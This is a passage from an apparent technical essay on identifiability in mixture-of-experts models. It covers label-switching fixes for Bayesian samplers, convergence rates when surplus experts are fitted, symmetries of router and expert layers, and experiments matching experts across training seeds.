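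Matthew Stephens (not the Stephens who wrote with Jasra and Holmes) published a method in 2000 that uses the observations instead of a single parameter. For each draw, it calculates every observation's probability of belonging to each group. It then averages these probabilities over the draws, renumbers the groups in each draw to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the average, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. If a teenager has an average probability of 0.9 of being in group 1 but 0.12 in one draw, swapping the groups in that draw gives 0.88, which is much closer to the average. The method measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and looks for the numbering that minimises the total divergence.

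The method separated the crabs into two groups without anyone specifying a constraint. It can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so Jasra and colleagues recommend trying several starting points. They also point out that it still imposes a constraint, which the analyst didn't choose directly and can depend on the measure of loss. Storage may also be a problem, because the version in the R package *label.switching* (2015) takes a probability for every draw, observation and group as input. For 10,000 draws of the marijuana model this is 4.7 million numbers, but the same number of draws for a million tokens and 64 experts would require 640 billion.

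Matching to a reference draw needs much less storage. The analyst takes one good parameter setting, often the draw with the highest posterior probability, and renumbers the groups in every other draw to match it as closely as possible. If the posterior has several different modes, the reference represents only one of them, and draws from the others may be numbered badly. The R package *pivmet* (2021) uses observations as the reference. It looks for one observation per group, such that no two ever share a group, and numbers the groups by where these observations fall. Such observations would be hard to find in the marijuana data, where even five answers of "never" leave considerable doubt about a teenager's group.

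Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter relabelled the marijuana draws by clustering. They described each group in each draw by 12 numbers, its chances of remaining in each of three states at each of four transitions. They then sorted these descriptions into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact clusters. This works if the groups are far enough apart. If both groups from the same draw fall in one cluster, the clustering doesn't show how to number them.

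An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting only quantities that don't depend on the labels, such as predictions for the population or the probability that two teenagers belong to the same group. The analyst can also divide the teenagers into groups this way, by choosing the division that best matches the draws on which pairs belong together. Jasra and colleagues often prefer this approach when they want a single result, such as a clustering. But the search can be slow and each new question needs its own calculation, so they prefer relabelling for describing many features of particular groups.

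### What more data can recover

Relabelling is useful only if the draws settle on the right groups as the data grow. Bariletto and colleagues proved in 2026 that the draws do this for a class of softmax-gated models with normal experts. They assume that the data come from such a model, and they fix one expert's gate coefficients at zero to remove the common shift. They measure error by comparing each fitted expert with the nearest true one, so the numbering doesn't affect the result.

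If the number of experts is known, the error in the parameters shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as much data. If the model may have too many experts, two or more fitted experts can share the same true expert. The error for that true expert shrinks only as the fourth root of 1/n, so halving it takes about sixteen times as much data. True experts matched by only one fitted expert keep the faster rate. The result for extra experts needs a stricter condition on the experts' form, which ordinary linear experts don't meet.

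Bariletto and colleagues also considered a prior over the number of experts. As the data grow, the posterior probability of the true number tends to one, except when the true parameter values fall in a set with zero prior probability. The proof doesn't specify this set, so one generally can't check whether the guarantee applies to a particular case. In practice, they suggest choosing the number with the highest value of a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. With 500 observations from three linear regimes and four inputs, this method picked three experts in 73 or 78 out of 100 simulations, depending on how sharply the regimes were separated. In most of the other simulations, it picked one expert too many.

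The theorems don't cover the marijuana model, whose experts are Markov chains. They also assume that every expert contributes to every prediction, so they don't cover the top-k routing used in language models.

### A missing name and a missing role

The same two groups appear in all four invented draws, and only their names are missing. Any sensible matching method would restore the names.

Matching cannot help if the groups differ between draws. This happens in the earlier example with a yes-or-no input, where one description has slopes of 2 and −2 and the other has slopes of −3 and 3. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter ran a sampler on 100 simulated observations from this model. The draws formed four clusters, two for each description, and k-means could not recover the original groups. Numbering the groups by their starting values doesn't work either. The group that starts at 2 has a slope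 of 2 in some draws and −3 in others, so if both descriptions appear equally often, its average slope is −0.5, which is wrong for both descriptions.

The rival description lacks a role, because none of its groups starts at 2 and rises. A matching algorithm will still pair the groups, just as it will pair the experts of two separately trained networks whether or not they perform the same function. The problem is visible after relabelling, when the draws for each group's slope still have two separate peaks. When Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter let the input take a third value, only the two numberings of the true groups remained, and k-means separated them easily.

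## Simulated data fitted with too many experts

Nobody knows how many distinct groups of teenagers the marijuana survey contained, or whether it contained any. In a simulation, the researcher chooses how many experts generate the data and can then fit a model with more, which statisticians call an over-specified model. As the sample grows, the model's predictions can approach the truth at the usual rate while some of its parameter estimates barely improve, even after one fixes the numbering of the experts and removes the common shift. Most of the theory comes from a group of statisticians around Huy Nguyen and Nhat Ho at the University of Texas at Austin.

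### Splitting an expert in two

In a softmax gate, an expert's weight is proportional to exp(c + w·x), where c is a constant and w is a vector of coefficients. If exp(c) is 6 for one expert, replacing that expert with two copies that have the same w and exp(c) values of 1 and 5 wouldn't change the model's output for any input. Neither would values of 2 and 4, or any two positive numbers that add up to 6. An analyst who doesn't know the right number of experts can't rule out redundant ones the way Jiang and Tanner did.

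Exact copies of an expert do little harm because the analyst can merge them and recover the original, but copies that differ slightly cause more trouble. Suppose two half-weight copies, with means of −0.5 and 0.5 and a variance of 0.75 each, replace an expert that predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The pair has the same overall mean and variance as the original, and its peak is only 2.3% lower. With means of −0.25 and 0.25 and a variance of 0.9375 each, the peak is only 0.1% lower.

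In general, if the copies move a small distance ε to either side and each variance falls by ε², the density changes by an amount proportional to ε⁴. With n observations, we can detect differences in density of roughly 1/√n. Setting ε⁴ equal to 1/√n gives an error of about n^(−1/8) in the means. This error shrinks very slowly as n grows, but it isn't a failure of identifiability, because unlimited data would still reveal the difference.

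### Two identities

Nguyen, Nguyen and Ho (2023), in *Demystifying Softmax Gating Function in Gaussian Mixture of Experts*, studied experts that predict a bell curve around a straight line. Each expert has a slope a, an intercept b and a variance s. The analysis concerns the product of an expert's density and the part of its gate weight that depends on x:

u = exp(w·x) N(y | a·x + b, s)

The difference between the fitted and true densities can be written as a sum of derivatives of u, each multiplied by errors in the parameters. If these derivatives were linearly independent, a small difference in density would force every error to be small, but some of them coincide.

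Take a single input x and write m for the mean, a·x + b. Differentiating u with respect to w brings down a factor of x. Differentiating with respect to b is the same as differentiating with respect to m. Doing both gives

∂²u/∂w∂b = x exp(w·x) ∂N/∂m

Changing a moves the mean x times as fast as changing b does, so ∂u/∂a is also x exp(w·x) ∂N/∂m and therefore equals the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂w∂b.

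The other identity is a property of the bell curve:

∂N/∂s = ½ [(y − m)²/s² − 1/s] N = ½ ∂²N/∂m²

Since b shifts m directly, the derivative of u in the variance is half its second derivative in b.

The first identity means that a change in the gate can have much the same effect as a change in the expert. Suppose we split an expert into two half-weight copies, then raise both w and b slightly in one copy and lower them by the same amounts in the other. The copy with the higher intercept gets more weight when x is positive and less when x is negative, so the average prediction rises for positive x and falls for negative x. The pair behaves much like a single expert with a steeper slope, although its combined weight also changes a little. The second identity means that moving two copies apart has nearly the same effect as increasing the variance, which is why the narrower pair of bell curves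 could closely match the original.

### Measuring the error

Like Bariletto and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues match each fitted expert to the nearest true one. The fitted experts matched to the same true expert form its Voronoi cell, a term from geometry for the region closest to a given point. *Convergence Rates for Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) illustrates this with ten fitted experts and six true ones, where one cell contains three fitted experts.

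The Voronoi loss adds up three kinds of error, weighting each expert's error by its value of exp(c). Δ is the difference between a fitted parameter and the true one.

- For every cell: the difference between the total of the fitted exp(c) values and the true value
- For an expert alone in its cell: |Δw| + |Δa| + |Δb| + |Δs|
- For experts that share a cell: |Δw|^r + |Δb|^r + |Δa|^(r/2) + |Δs|^(r/2)

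This is slightly simplified. The full definition also chooses the common shift that makes the loss smallest.

The power r is the lowest order at which the errors of experts in the same cell can no longer cancel. Nguyen and colleagues find it by asking when a system of polynomial equations stops having solutions. They prove that r is 4 for two experts and 6 for three, and conjecture that it is always twice the number of experts in the cell.

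They then prove that the loss shrinks as n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. With two experts in a cell, |Δb|⁴ shrinks at that rate, so Δb shrinks as n^(−1/8). The table gives the guaranteed rates and the factor by which the data must grow to halve each error.

| Fitted experts in the cell | Gate coefficients and intercepts | Data to halve the error | Slopes and variances | Data to halve the error |
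|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |

If an intercept has an error of 0.1 with 1,000 observations, reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 4,000 observations when the expert is alone in its cell and about 256,000 when it shares the cell with one other. Some parameters may have smaller errors than their guarantees imply. The pair of bell curves shows that intercepts can be this hard to estimate, but the gate coefficients don't change in that example.

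The error in the predicted density still shrinks as n^(−1/2) with any number of surplus experts. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the individual experts are close to the true ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on data simulated from a model with two experts, with x between 0 and 1. One expert's line falls from 15 to −5 and the other's rises from −5 to 15, and the gate switches between them at about x = 0.32. They fitted models with two, three and four experts to samples of up to 100,000 observations. In all three cases, the loss fell at a rate of about n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size.

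This agrees with the theorem but doesn't directly test the slow rates, because the loss already raises the errors in shared cells to higher powers. They did not plot the intercepts or gate coefficients separately. They also started the fitting algorithm close to the true parameters, which nobody could do with real data. Even so, the algorithm was so unstable with surplus experts that they left the error bars off those plots.

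### Straight and curved experts

A neural-network expert usually outputs a value rather than a normal distribution. *On Least Square Estimation in Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts* (Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo, 2024) therefore models the data as a weighted average of expert outputs plus noise, and fits the model by least squares.

For this setting they introduced a condition called strong identifiability. Let h(x, η) be the output of an expert with parameters η. The condition concerns h, its first and second derivatives in η, the products of x with h and with the first derivatives, and the product of x² with h. (With several inputs, each input takes the place of x, and each product of two inputs takes the place of x².) The expert is strongly identifiable if these functions are linearly independent for any set of distinct experts, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero at every x unless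 all the weights are zero. The factors of x represent small changes to the gate, so the condition prevents changes to the gate from having the same effect as changes to the experts, up to second order.

Linear experts fail it because, if h = a·x + b, the derivative in a is x, which is also x times the derivative in b. The consequences are worse than in the bell-curve model, since two equally weighted copies with intercepts b + ε and b − ε average to exactly a·x + b for any ε. Nguyen and colleagues use almost this pair to prove that the error for linear experts can shrink more slowly than any power of n, perhaps only as 1/log n. The 2025 paper describes linear experts as needing exponentially many data points, but for this pair no amount of data is enough. The squared error is the same for ε = 0.01 as for ε = 1, so the intercepts are not identifiable.

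The ambiguity disappears when the expert function is curved, as with sigmoid(a·x + b). The average of the two copies then differs from the original by about ε²/2 times the second derivative of the sigmoid. No other parameter can cancel that difference, so ε shrinks as n^(−1/4). Bariletto and colleagues found the same rate for surplus experts.

This sigmoid expert isn't strongly identifiable either, because its derivative in a is still x times its derivative in b. Nguyen and colleagues cover it with a separate condition on the activation function, the nonlinear function the expert applies. Sigmoid and GELU, a smooth activation function used in many transformers, satisfy this condition. Their theory also requires every expert to depend on its input. An expert with a = 0 outputs a constant, and two other constants can average to the same value, which is the same problem that linear experts have.

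In simulations with two true experts and up to 100,000 observations, the loss for sigmoid experts fell as n^(−0.54) with the right number of experts and n^(−0.57) with one too many. For linear experts, the rates were n^(−0.06) and n^(−0.04). At n^(−0.04), halving the loss would take about 34 million times as much data. The two kinds of expert had different loss functions, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. The pair with offsetting intercepts requires a surplus expert, so it can't explain the slow rate for linear experts when their number was right.

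### Sigmoid gates

A sigmoid gate gives each expert a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−c − w·x)), and the weights don't have to sum to one. Nguyen, Ho and Rinaldo (2024), in *Sigmoid Gating is More Sample Efficient than Softmax Gating*, argue that this makes the experts easier to estimate. If the weight depends on x, two sigmoids cannot add up to the original at every x, so an expert can't be split exactly into two. They prove that the experts can be estimated at a rate of n^(−1/2) in this case, even if they are linear.

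However, the estimates then converge to the best approximation that uses the surplus experts, which is generally not the model that generated the data. The fast rate is the rate of convergence to this approximation, not to the true experts. If the weight of the split expert doesn't depend on x, exact splitting is possible again, and the rates are the same as for softmax.

Their simulation has the same difficulty. They generated data from eight experts with a softmax gate and 32 inputs, then fitted nine experts with each type of gate. For experts with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the loss fell as n^(−0.51) with the sigmoid gate and n^(−0.24) with the softmax gate. For linear experts, the rates were n^(−0.40) and n^(−0.11). Because the data came from a softmax gate, the sigmoid results presumably describe convergence to an approximation.

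In *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function*, Pham, Cao and colleagues (2026) multiplied each sigmoid by an adjustable positive number and rescaled the weights to sum to one, so that the gate can converge to the truth. This makes exact splitting possible again, and experts that share a cell converge as n^(−1/4). For the classification models they studied, softmax has the same rate unless some expert ignores its input, in which case softmax becomes much slower. Sigmoid's advantage is therefore narrower than the earlier paper suggested. They also cite DeepSeek-V3, which has sigmoid gates and outperforms DeepSeek-V2, which has softmax gates, but so much else changed between those two language models that the comparison is weak evidence about gates.

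Some gates also divide the scores by a temperature that is learned in training. Pham and colleagues prove that this makes the estimates converge more slowly than any power of n, and find rates of n^(−0.11) and n^(−0.15) in simulations. Doubling the temperature and all of the gate's constants and coefficients leaves the output unchanged, much as in the example y = a·b·x. The model is therefore not identifiable, although they describe it as such, unless the temperature or the scale of the coefficients is fixed. Their solution is to base the score on the distance between the input and a vector for each expert, which removes this ambiguity. The simulated rates then improve to n^(−0.52) and n^(−0.50).

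### Top-k routing

Nguyen, Yan and colleagues (2023) extended the bell-curve theory to top-k routing in *Statistical Perspective of Top-K Sparse Softmax Gating Mixture of Experts*. With the right number of experts, they again obtained a rate of n^(−1/2) for every parameter. Their proof requires the fitted and true gates to divide the inputs into exactly the same regions once the estimates are close enough. This holds with one input variable, because they rank experts by w·x alone and the ranking can only change at x = 0. With several variables, a small error in a gate coefficient tilts the boundary between two regions, so the proof seems not to cover that case.

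Surplus experts create a new problem here, because the fitted model may select them in place of experts it needs. Suppose the true model has experts A, B and C and runs two of them for each input. A fitted model with two copies of A may select both copies where A scores highest, and so omit B. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the fitted model must run at least as many experts as the k fullest cells contain in total, which is three in this example. The requirement looks too strict when k = 1, since each of A's inputs could go to either of two identical copies and the output would still be right.

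If the model runs enough experts, the rates are the same as without top-k routing. With k = 1, the chosen expert always has full weight, so a change in the gate can no longer have the same effect as a change in an expert's slope. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the success of large models that run one expert per token. That seems doubtful, because the slow rates affect the parameter estimates and not the predictions. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examines whether top-k routing can keep the guarantees on prediction error that hold when every expert runs.

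### Language models without a true number of experts

Language models learn from text that no mixture of experts generated, so there is no true number of experts and there are no true experts to serve as the centres of Voronoi cells. With unlimited data, the best fit would approach the closest approximation the model can produce, but several approximations may be equally close. Pham and colleagues add that the experts in such an approximation need not be well separated, so the argument from Voronoi cells may not hold.

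The theorems also assume the best possible fit as the sample grows, but developers stop training at whatever parameters the optimiser has reached. Another assumption, strong identifiability, fails for an expert with several hidden units, because reordering the units doesn't change the expert's output.

For these reasons, we can't use the rates to work out how much text it would take to estimate an expert in a language model accurately. The algebra of splitting applies better to language models, since it doesn't depend on where the data came from. If a layer with a softmax router runs two identical experts together, only their combined weight affects the output.

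Experts that are similar but not identical can also make estimation less accurate, even when none of them are surplus. In *Improving Minimax Estimation Rates for Contaminated Mixture of Multinomial Logistic Experts*, Yan, Le and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier with one frozen expert and one trainable expert, a simplified version of adding a small trainable module to a pretrained model. When both experts have the same form, halving the distance between their parameters roughly doubles the error in the trainable expert and quadruples the error in the gate's constant. They prove that no estimation method can avoid this. If the experts have different forms, so that neither can turn into the other, the errors shrink at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. These results still assume that the model is correct.

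Load balancing might make similar experts more common. Surplus experts went idle in the vowel experiment, but with load balancing, several experts in a layer could instead compute nearly the same function. Experiments that remove or swap experts could test whether this happens.

In the bell-curve theory, the sum of exp(c) over fitted experts that share a cell converges at the rate n^(−1/2), even when the experts' other parameters converge much more slowly. If something similar holds in language models, it is safer to describe what a set of similar experts does together than what each one contributes.

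## Small transformers trained from different seeds

In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) study what a neural layer's output determines about its parameters. Their theorems therefore don't depend on where the data came from, unlike the theory of surplus experts. They also inserted mixture-of-experts layers into small transformers, trained several copies from different random seeds, and tried to match the experts of one copy with those of another.

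### When every expert runs

Their first theorem concerns dense gating, where every expert runs on every input. The layer computes

output = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

where Eᵢ is expert i, a feed-forward network with ReLU activations, and the weights gᵢ are a softmax of the scores rᵢ·h + bᵢ. Apart from the constants bᵢ, these are the same scores as before.

The output of such a layer contains less information about the experts than the output of a statistical mixture does. A mixture of normal distributions can show a separate cluster for each expert at a single input. The layer produces one vector for each input, so the only evidence about the separate experts is how that vector changes with h.

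This turns out to be enough under two conditions. No two experts may compute the same function, and no two pairs of experts may have the same difference between their router vectors. If two layers meet these conditions and give the same output for every h, then they have the same number of experts, and they differ at most by a renumbering and a common shift of the router vectors and constants. Experts that correspond under the renumbering compute the same function everywhere. (With only two experts, one must also assume that their router vectors differ. Otherwise the layer outputs a fixed average of the two, and many pairs of experts have the same average.)

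To prove this, Tran and colleagues set the two outputs equal and multiply out the softmax denominators, which gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ exp((rᵢ + r′ⱼ)·h + bᵢ + b′ⱼ) (Eᵢ(h) − E′ⱼ(h)) = 0

where the primes mark the second layer. A ReLU network is linear, apart from a constant, on each of finitely many pieces of the input space. Within a small region, the left side is therefore a sum of exponentials multiplied by simple polynomials. Exponentials with different exponents cannot cancel each other, even with polynomial factors. Whenever a sum rᵢ + r′ⱼ occurs only once, the two experts in that term must be identical. The condition on differences ensures that enough of these sums occur only once.

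The theorem fails without this condition. Tran and colleagues give an example with a single input x and three experts with constant outputs. The following numbers are one choice for their example, with the weights shown before division by their total.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, first layer | −5 | 0 | 10 |
| Weight, first layer | e^(−x) | 3 | 2e^x |
| Output, second layer | −5 | 1 | 10 |
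| Weight, second layer | 2e^(−x) | 5 | 3e^x |

At x = 0 the first layer gives (−5 + 0 + 20)/6 and the second gives (−10 + 5 + 30)/10, which are both 2.5. The layers agree at every other x too, so we can't tell from their outputs whether the middle expert outputs 0 or 1. Both layers compute the same function as a layer with only two experts, which output −5 and 10 with weights proportional to 1 and e^x. The middle expert is therefore redundant, even though it isn't a copy of either neighbour. This is possible because the router coefficients −1, 0 and 1 are evenly spaced. Exactly equal spacing would be very unlikely in a large trained model, but approximately equal spacing might still make experts hard to tell apart.

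### Inputs an expert never receives

The second theorem covers top-k routing with k greater than 1, where the weights are a softmax over only the chosen experts, and it needs stronger conditions. Any two experts must differ somewhere in every region of the input space, however small. ReLU(x) and the constant function 0, for example, fail this condition because they are equal for all negative x. The differences between consecutive router vectors must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

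Linear independence guarantees that for any set of k experts, some hidden state selects that set. Without it, two layers with different scores can produce identical outputs, as Tran and colleagues show using four experts, k = 2 and a single input x. The scores are −2x, −x, x and 2x in one layer, and −3x, −2x, 2x and 3x in the other. Both layers use experts 1 and 2 when x is negative and experts 3 and 4 when x is positive. The scores of the two chosen experts differ by the same amount in both layers, so the outputs are identical. The gap between the scores of experts 2 and 3 is 2x in one layer and 4x in the other, but this doesn't affect the output because those two experts never run together.

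A layer with n experts needs hidden states of at least n − 1 dimensions to meet the condition. Language models usually have many more dimensions than this. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) lists three Qwen models with 128 or 256 experts per layer and hidden states of 2,048 dimensions. However, the theorem assumes equal outputs for every possible hidden state, and the text a model processes may never produce the hidden states for which the router would select a particular pair of experts.

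Under these conditions, two layers with the same output again have the same number of experts, and their routers agree up to renumbering and a common shift. The guarantee for the experts is weaker than with dense gating, because corresponding experts need to agree only on inputs the router sends to them.

Suppose the router selects an expert only when x is positive, and the expert computes ReLU(x). Adding a second neuron would turn it into ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The two versions behave differently for negative x, but the layer's output is the same because the expert never runs there. How an expert would respond to a token it never receives therefore depends on its weights and can't be determined from the model's output. Knowing this response can still be useful, for instance to predict the effect of changing the router. Experiments can measure it by forcing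 tokens through experts the router did not choose.

Smooth activation functions such as GELU complicate the argument. GELU is analytic, and two analytic functions that agree throughout any region, however small, agree everywhere. If every alternative layer must also use GELU experts, then knowing an expert's exact output throughout the region of inputs routed to it would in principle determine its output everywhere else. In practice, text supplies a finite number of hidden states, and two experts can agree on those to many decimal places while differing greatly elsewhere.

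### Scaling the router when k is 1

Tran and colleagues leave out k = 1 because it allows further changes. If the chosen expert always has a weight of 1, the scores only determine which expert is chosen. Multiplying every router vector and constant by the same positive number doesn't change that choice. Doubling them, for example, turns scores of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, and the first expert still runs at full weight. This makes the lengths of the centred router vectors arbitrary, but not the angles between them.

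Some layers that run one expert per token multiply that expert's output by its weight in a softmax over all the experts. Scaling the router's scores then changes the layer's output. With two experts, for example, scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring expert a weight of 0.73, while scores of 4 and 2 give it 0.88. The output depends on the size of the gap between the scores as well as its sign, so the router can no longer be rescaled freely. An expert that doesn't run also affects the output, because its score is in the softmax denominator.

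### Neurons and rotations

The theorems treat each expert as a single function, regardless of which weights produce it. Reordering an expert's hidden neurons, for example, leaves the function unchanged. *Merge, Then Compress* (2023) notes that an expert with d hidden neurons has d! equivalent orderings. An expert with 768 neurons, the width in Qwen3, has about 10^1,884. The same paper found that aligning the neurons of similar experts before merging them gave a better compressed model.

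With ReLU, one can also rescale a neuron by multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For instance, 3 × ReLU(2x) and 6 × ReLU(x) are equal for every x. This doesn't work with GELU, because doubling its input doesn't exactly double its output. Many recent language models use experts in which each neuron multiplies a smooth function of one projection of the hidden state by a second projection. In these experts, one can rescale the second projection but not the first.

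Rotating the hidden state changes the whole model. Suppose we apply the same rotation Q to everything that writes to the hidden state and adjust everything that reads from it to compensate. Each router vector r becomes Qr and each hidden state h becomes Qh. Rotations preserve inner products, so every score stays the same:

(Qr)·(Qh) = r·h

The model must also normalise its hidden states in a way that is compatible with rotation. Dividing a vector by its length is compatible, once any per-coordinate scale factors are moved into the next layer's weights. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which restricts the rotations that leave its outputs exactly unchanged. For rotations that do, a claim that a router vector has a large value in its 300th coordinate describes only the stored numbers. These rotations preserve inner products between router vectors and hidden states.

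Rotation also makes it harder to compare separately trained models. Their hidden states could represent the same information in different directions, and experts with the same role would then have very different router vectors.

### Moving work to the shared expert

A shared expert S allows another change. If the weights vᵢ of the chosen experts sum to one, we can add any function f to every routed expert and subtract it from the shared expert:

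Σ vᵢ (Eᵢ(h) + f(h)) + S(h) − f(h) = Σ vᵢ Eᵢ(h) + S(h)

The extra terms cancel because the weighted copies of f add up to one f. Suppose two routed experts multiply the hidden state by 3 and 5, and the shared expert outputs zero. The layer's output would be the same if the routed experts multiplied the hidden state by 1 and 3 instead, and the shared expert multiplied it by 2. The shared expert contributes nothing in the first version but a large part of the output in the second.

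The experts must be able to represent the new functions, and experts of fixed width often can't, because an expert whose neurons are all in use may be unable to represent f as well. The exchange is certainly possible in some cases. If the experts end by adding a constant vector, one can move any constant from the routed experts to the shared one. If every routed expert contains the same neuron and the shared expert has an unused one, one can move that neuron too.

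Whether the weights sum to one depends on the model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* examined six models. Four rescale the chosen weights to sum to one, but Qwen1.5 and OLMoE do not. The DeepSeekMoE layer that Tran and colleagues define doesn't rescale them either. In the first section's example with four experts, the two chosen weights were 0.61 and 0.22. Adding f to each routed expert would add only 0.83f to the output, so subtracting f from the shared expert would leave an error of −0.17f.

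Where the exchange is possible, we can't determine how much a routed expert or the shared expert contributes on its own. The difference between two routed experts' outputs stays the same under the exchange, so comparisons between them are safer. The exchange resembles choosing a baseline bloc in the election model, except that the arbitrary quantity is a function instead of a row of coefficients.

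### Matching experts between copies

A mixture-of-experts layer trained from two different seeds usually learns two different functions, so the theorems don't apply directly. But they still show which differences to remove before comparing the copies. Tran and colleagues' algorithm first renumbers the experts to match them across the copies, then reorders the neurons within each matched pair.

The matching procedure can pair experts by their gates or by their own weights. For gates, it subtracts the average router vector and the average constant in each copy, which removes any common shift, and measures the distance between every expert in one copy and every expert in the other. It then picks the pairing with the smallest total distance. There are 24 possible pairings with four experts and about 21 trillion with 16, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Statisticians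 can use the same algorithm to relabel the draws of a sampler.

The algorithm compares expert weights using matrices built from their inner products. Reordering the neurons doesn't affect these matrices, but they can also stay the same when the expert's function changes, for example if we reorder the incoming weights and leave the outgoing ones in place. Two experts can therefore match closely even if they compute different functions.

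The test of a match is to move gradually from one copy's parameters to the other's and track the loss. If A and B are the two sets of parameters and L is the loss, the loss barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

L(tA + (1 − t)B) − [tL(A) + (1 − t)L(B)]

Two copies are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier on the straight line between their weights is close to zero. Suppose expert 1 computes x and expert 2 computes −x in one copy, and the other copy has them in reverse order. Halfway between the copies, both experts output zero, so the layer does too. If we first renumber the experts in one copy to match the other, the layer stays the same along the whole path.

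Tran and colleagues used vision transformers on image data and GPT-2 on text. They took a pretrained network, replaced the feed-forward network in one or more layers with a mixture of 2 to 16 experts, and trained the new layers from several seeds. They tested dense gating, top-2 routing, and top-2 routing with a shared expert.

Four experts have only 24 possible orderings, so the algorithm's choice could be compared with all of them. In 12-layer vision transformers trained on two sets of small images, the chosen ordering had an average rank between 1.9 and 4.6, where 1 is the ordering with the lowest loss barrier. A random choice would average 12.5. Matching by gates worked about as well as matching by expert weights, which is some evidence that an expert's gate and its function develop together in a similar way in each copy.

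The algorithm usually missed the best ordering, but this made little difference to the barrier. At worst, the chosen ordering left about 5% of the gap between the best ordering and no matching. In the last layer of the densely gated network, the chosen ordering ranked 4.6 on average but left only 0.13% of the gap. Several orderings must have been almost equally good there, so we can't infer from a low barrier which expert in one copy corresponds to which in the other.

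For GPT-2 with one replaced layer, the table compares the full algorithm with a version that aligns neurons but leaves the experts in their original order. The trained models have a loss of about 3.44.

| Design | Experts | Barrier with full matching | Barrier without matching experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense gating | 4 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| Dense gating | 8 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| Top-2 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.86 |
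| Top-2 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| Top-2 with shared expert | 4 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Top-2 with shared expert | 8 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

Matching lowered the barrier at least 25-fold in every row. Each figure averages only three pairs of copies, and the unmatched barriers vary a lot between pairs, but the matched barriers are consistently very small.

The results are much weaker when every layer has experts. On the same text, matching then lowers the barriers for GPT-2 from 3.9–6.2 to 0.57–1.17. The remaining barriers still multiply perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 1.8 to 3.2, so these copies are not connected in the sense of the definition, although Tran and colleagues conclude that linear mode connectivity persists in all cases. With dense gating, the matched barrier also rises steadily with the number of experts, from 0.57 for two to 0.93 for eight.

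A low barrier can also arise without any match between the experts. In a six-layer vision transformer with a densely gated mixture in the fourth layer, the barrier was only 0.014 before any matching, on a loss of about 0.86. Averaging the unmatched experts did almost no harm, presumably because the network depended little on that layer. Matching reduced the barrier to 0.001, but this reduction is weak evidence about the experts' roles. The evidence is better for the first layer of a four-layer network, where matching lowered the barrier from 1.16 to 0.09.

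Tran and colleagues found the same problem in text tasks with ordinary feed-forward layers. When they replaced one layer's weights with random ones in a news article classifier, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 76.6%, and further training restored it. The barrier between two retrained copies was 0.0007 without matching. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier may be this small mainly because the replacement disturbed the network so little.

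### The effect of a common base

In the main experiments, Tran and colleagues froze all the pretrained parameters and trained only the inserted layers in each copy. When they replaced one layer, the new experts in every copy received the same hidden state for a given token, and the same later layers processed their output, so the hidden states could not differ by a rotation between copies. Even when they replaced every feed-forward layer, the copies shared their embeddings and attention layers.

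The paper is also inconsistent about the starting weights of the inserted layers. The main text describes the models as independently initialised, but an appendix says they started from identical random initialisations. Different starting weights seem more likely, because the barriers without expert matching would be surprisingly large if each expert had started from the same weights in every copy. If the starting weights were identical, the experiments would provide even less evidence that separately trained experts develop the same roles.

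Work on combining models suggests that separately trained experts are easier to merge when they share a frozen base. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model whose experts were trained separately on different owners' data. When each expert continued training from the same starting model, the experts diverged too much to merge easily. *FlexOlmo* therefore trains each new expert alongside a frozen copy of the original feed-forward network, and freezes the attention layers too. We should expect experts with no shared starting point to be at least as hard to merge.

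*The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) merged "experts", meaning whole fine-tuned models, that came from two different pretrained networks. Reordering the neurons made merging possible, but the merged model's activations had distorted statistics, which hurt its performance. So some correspondence can exist between models without a common base, although matching neurons doesn't recover all of it.

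### Evidence from other seeds

No published study appears to match individual experts between separately pretrained language models. The closest published comparison is in a vision model. In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to imitate the large vision models CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM. Four of the student's layers had 15 routed experts each, three of which ran per token.

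The training was repeated with different seeds, and how often each expert ran was recorded while the student imitated each teacher. After the experts were matched using the Hungarian algorithm, every run showed a similar pattern. In the early and middle layers, the student used different groups of experts for different teachers, with more overlap in the deepest layer.

This is evidence that a division of labour can recur across seeds, but it is weaker than it looks. The comparison is visual, with no measure of how similar the runs are. Matching would also make unrelated runs look somewhat alike, because it pairs the experts with the most similar frequencies and each expert has only three. Tang and colleagues don't report how well randomly shuffled frequencies would match. The router also received the identity of the current teacher as an input, which gave it a ready-made way to divide the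 work that a language model's router doesn't have.

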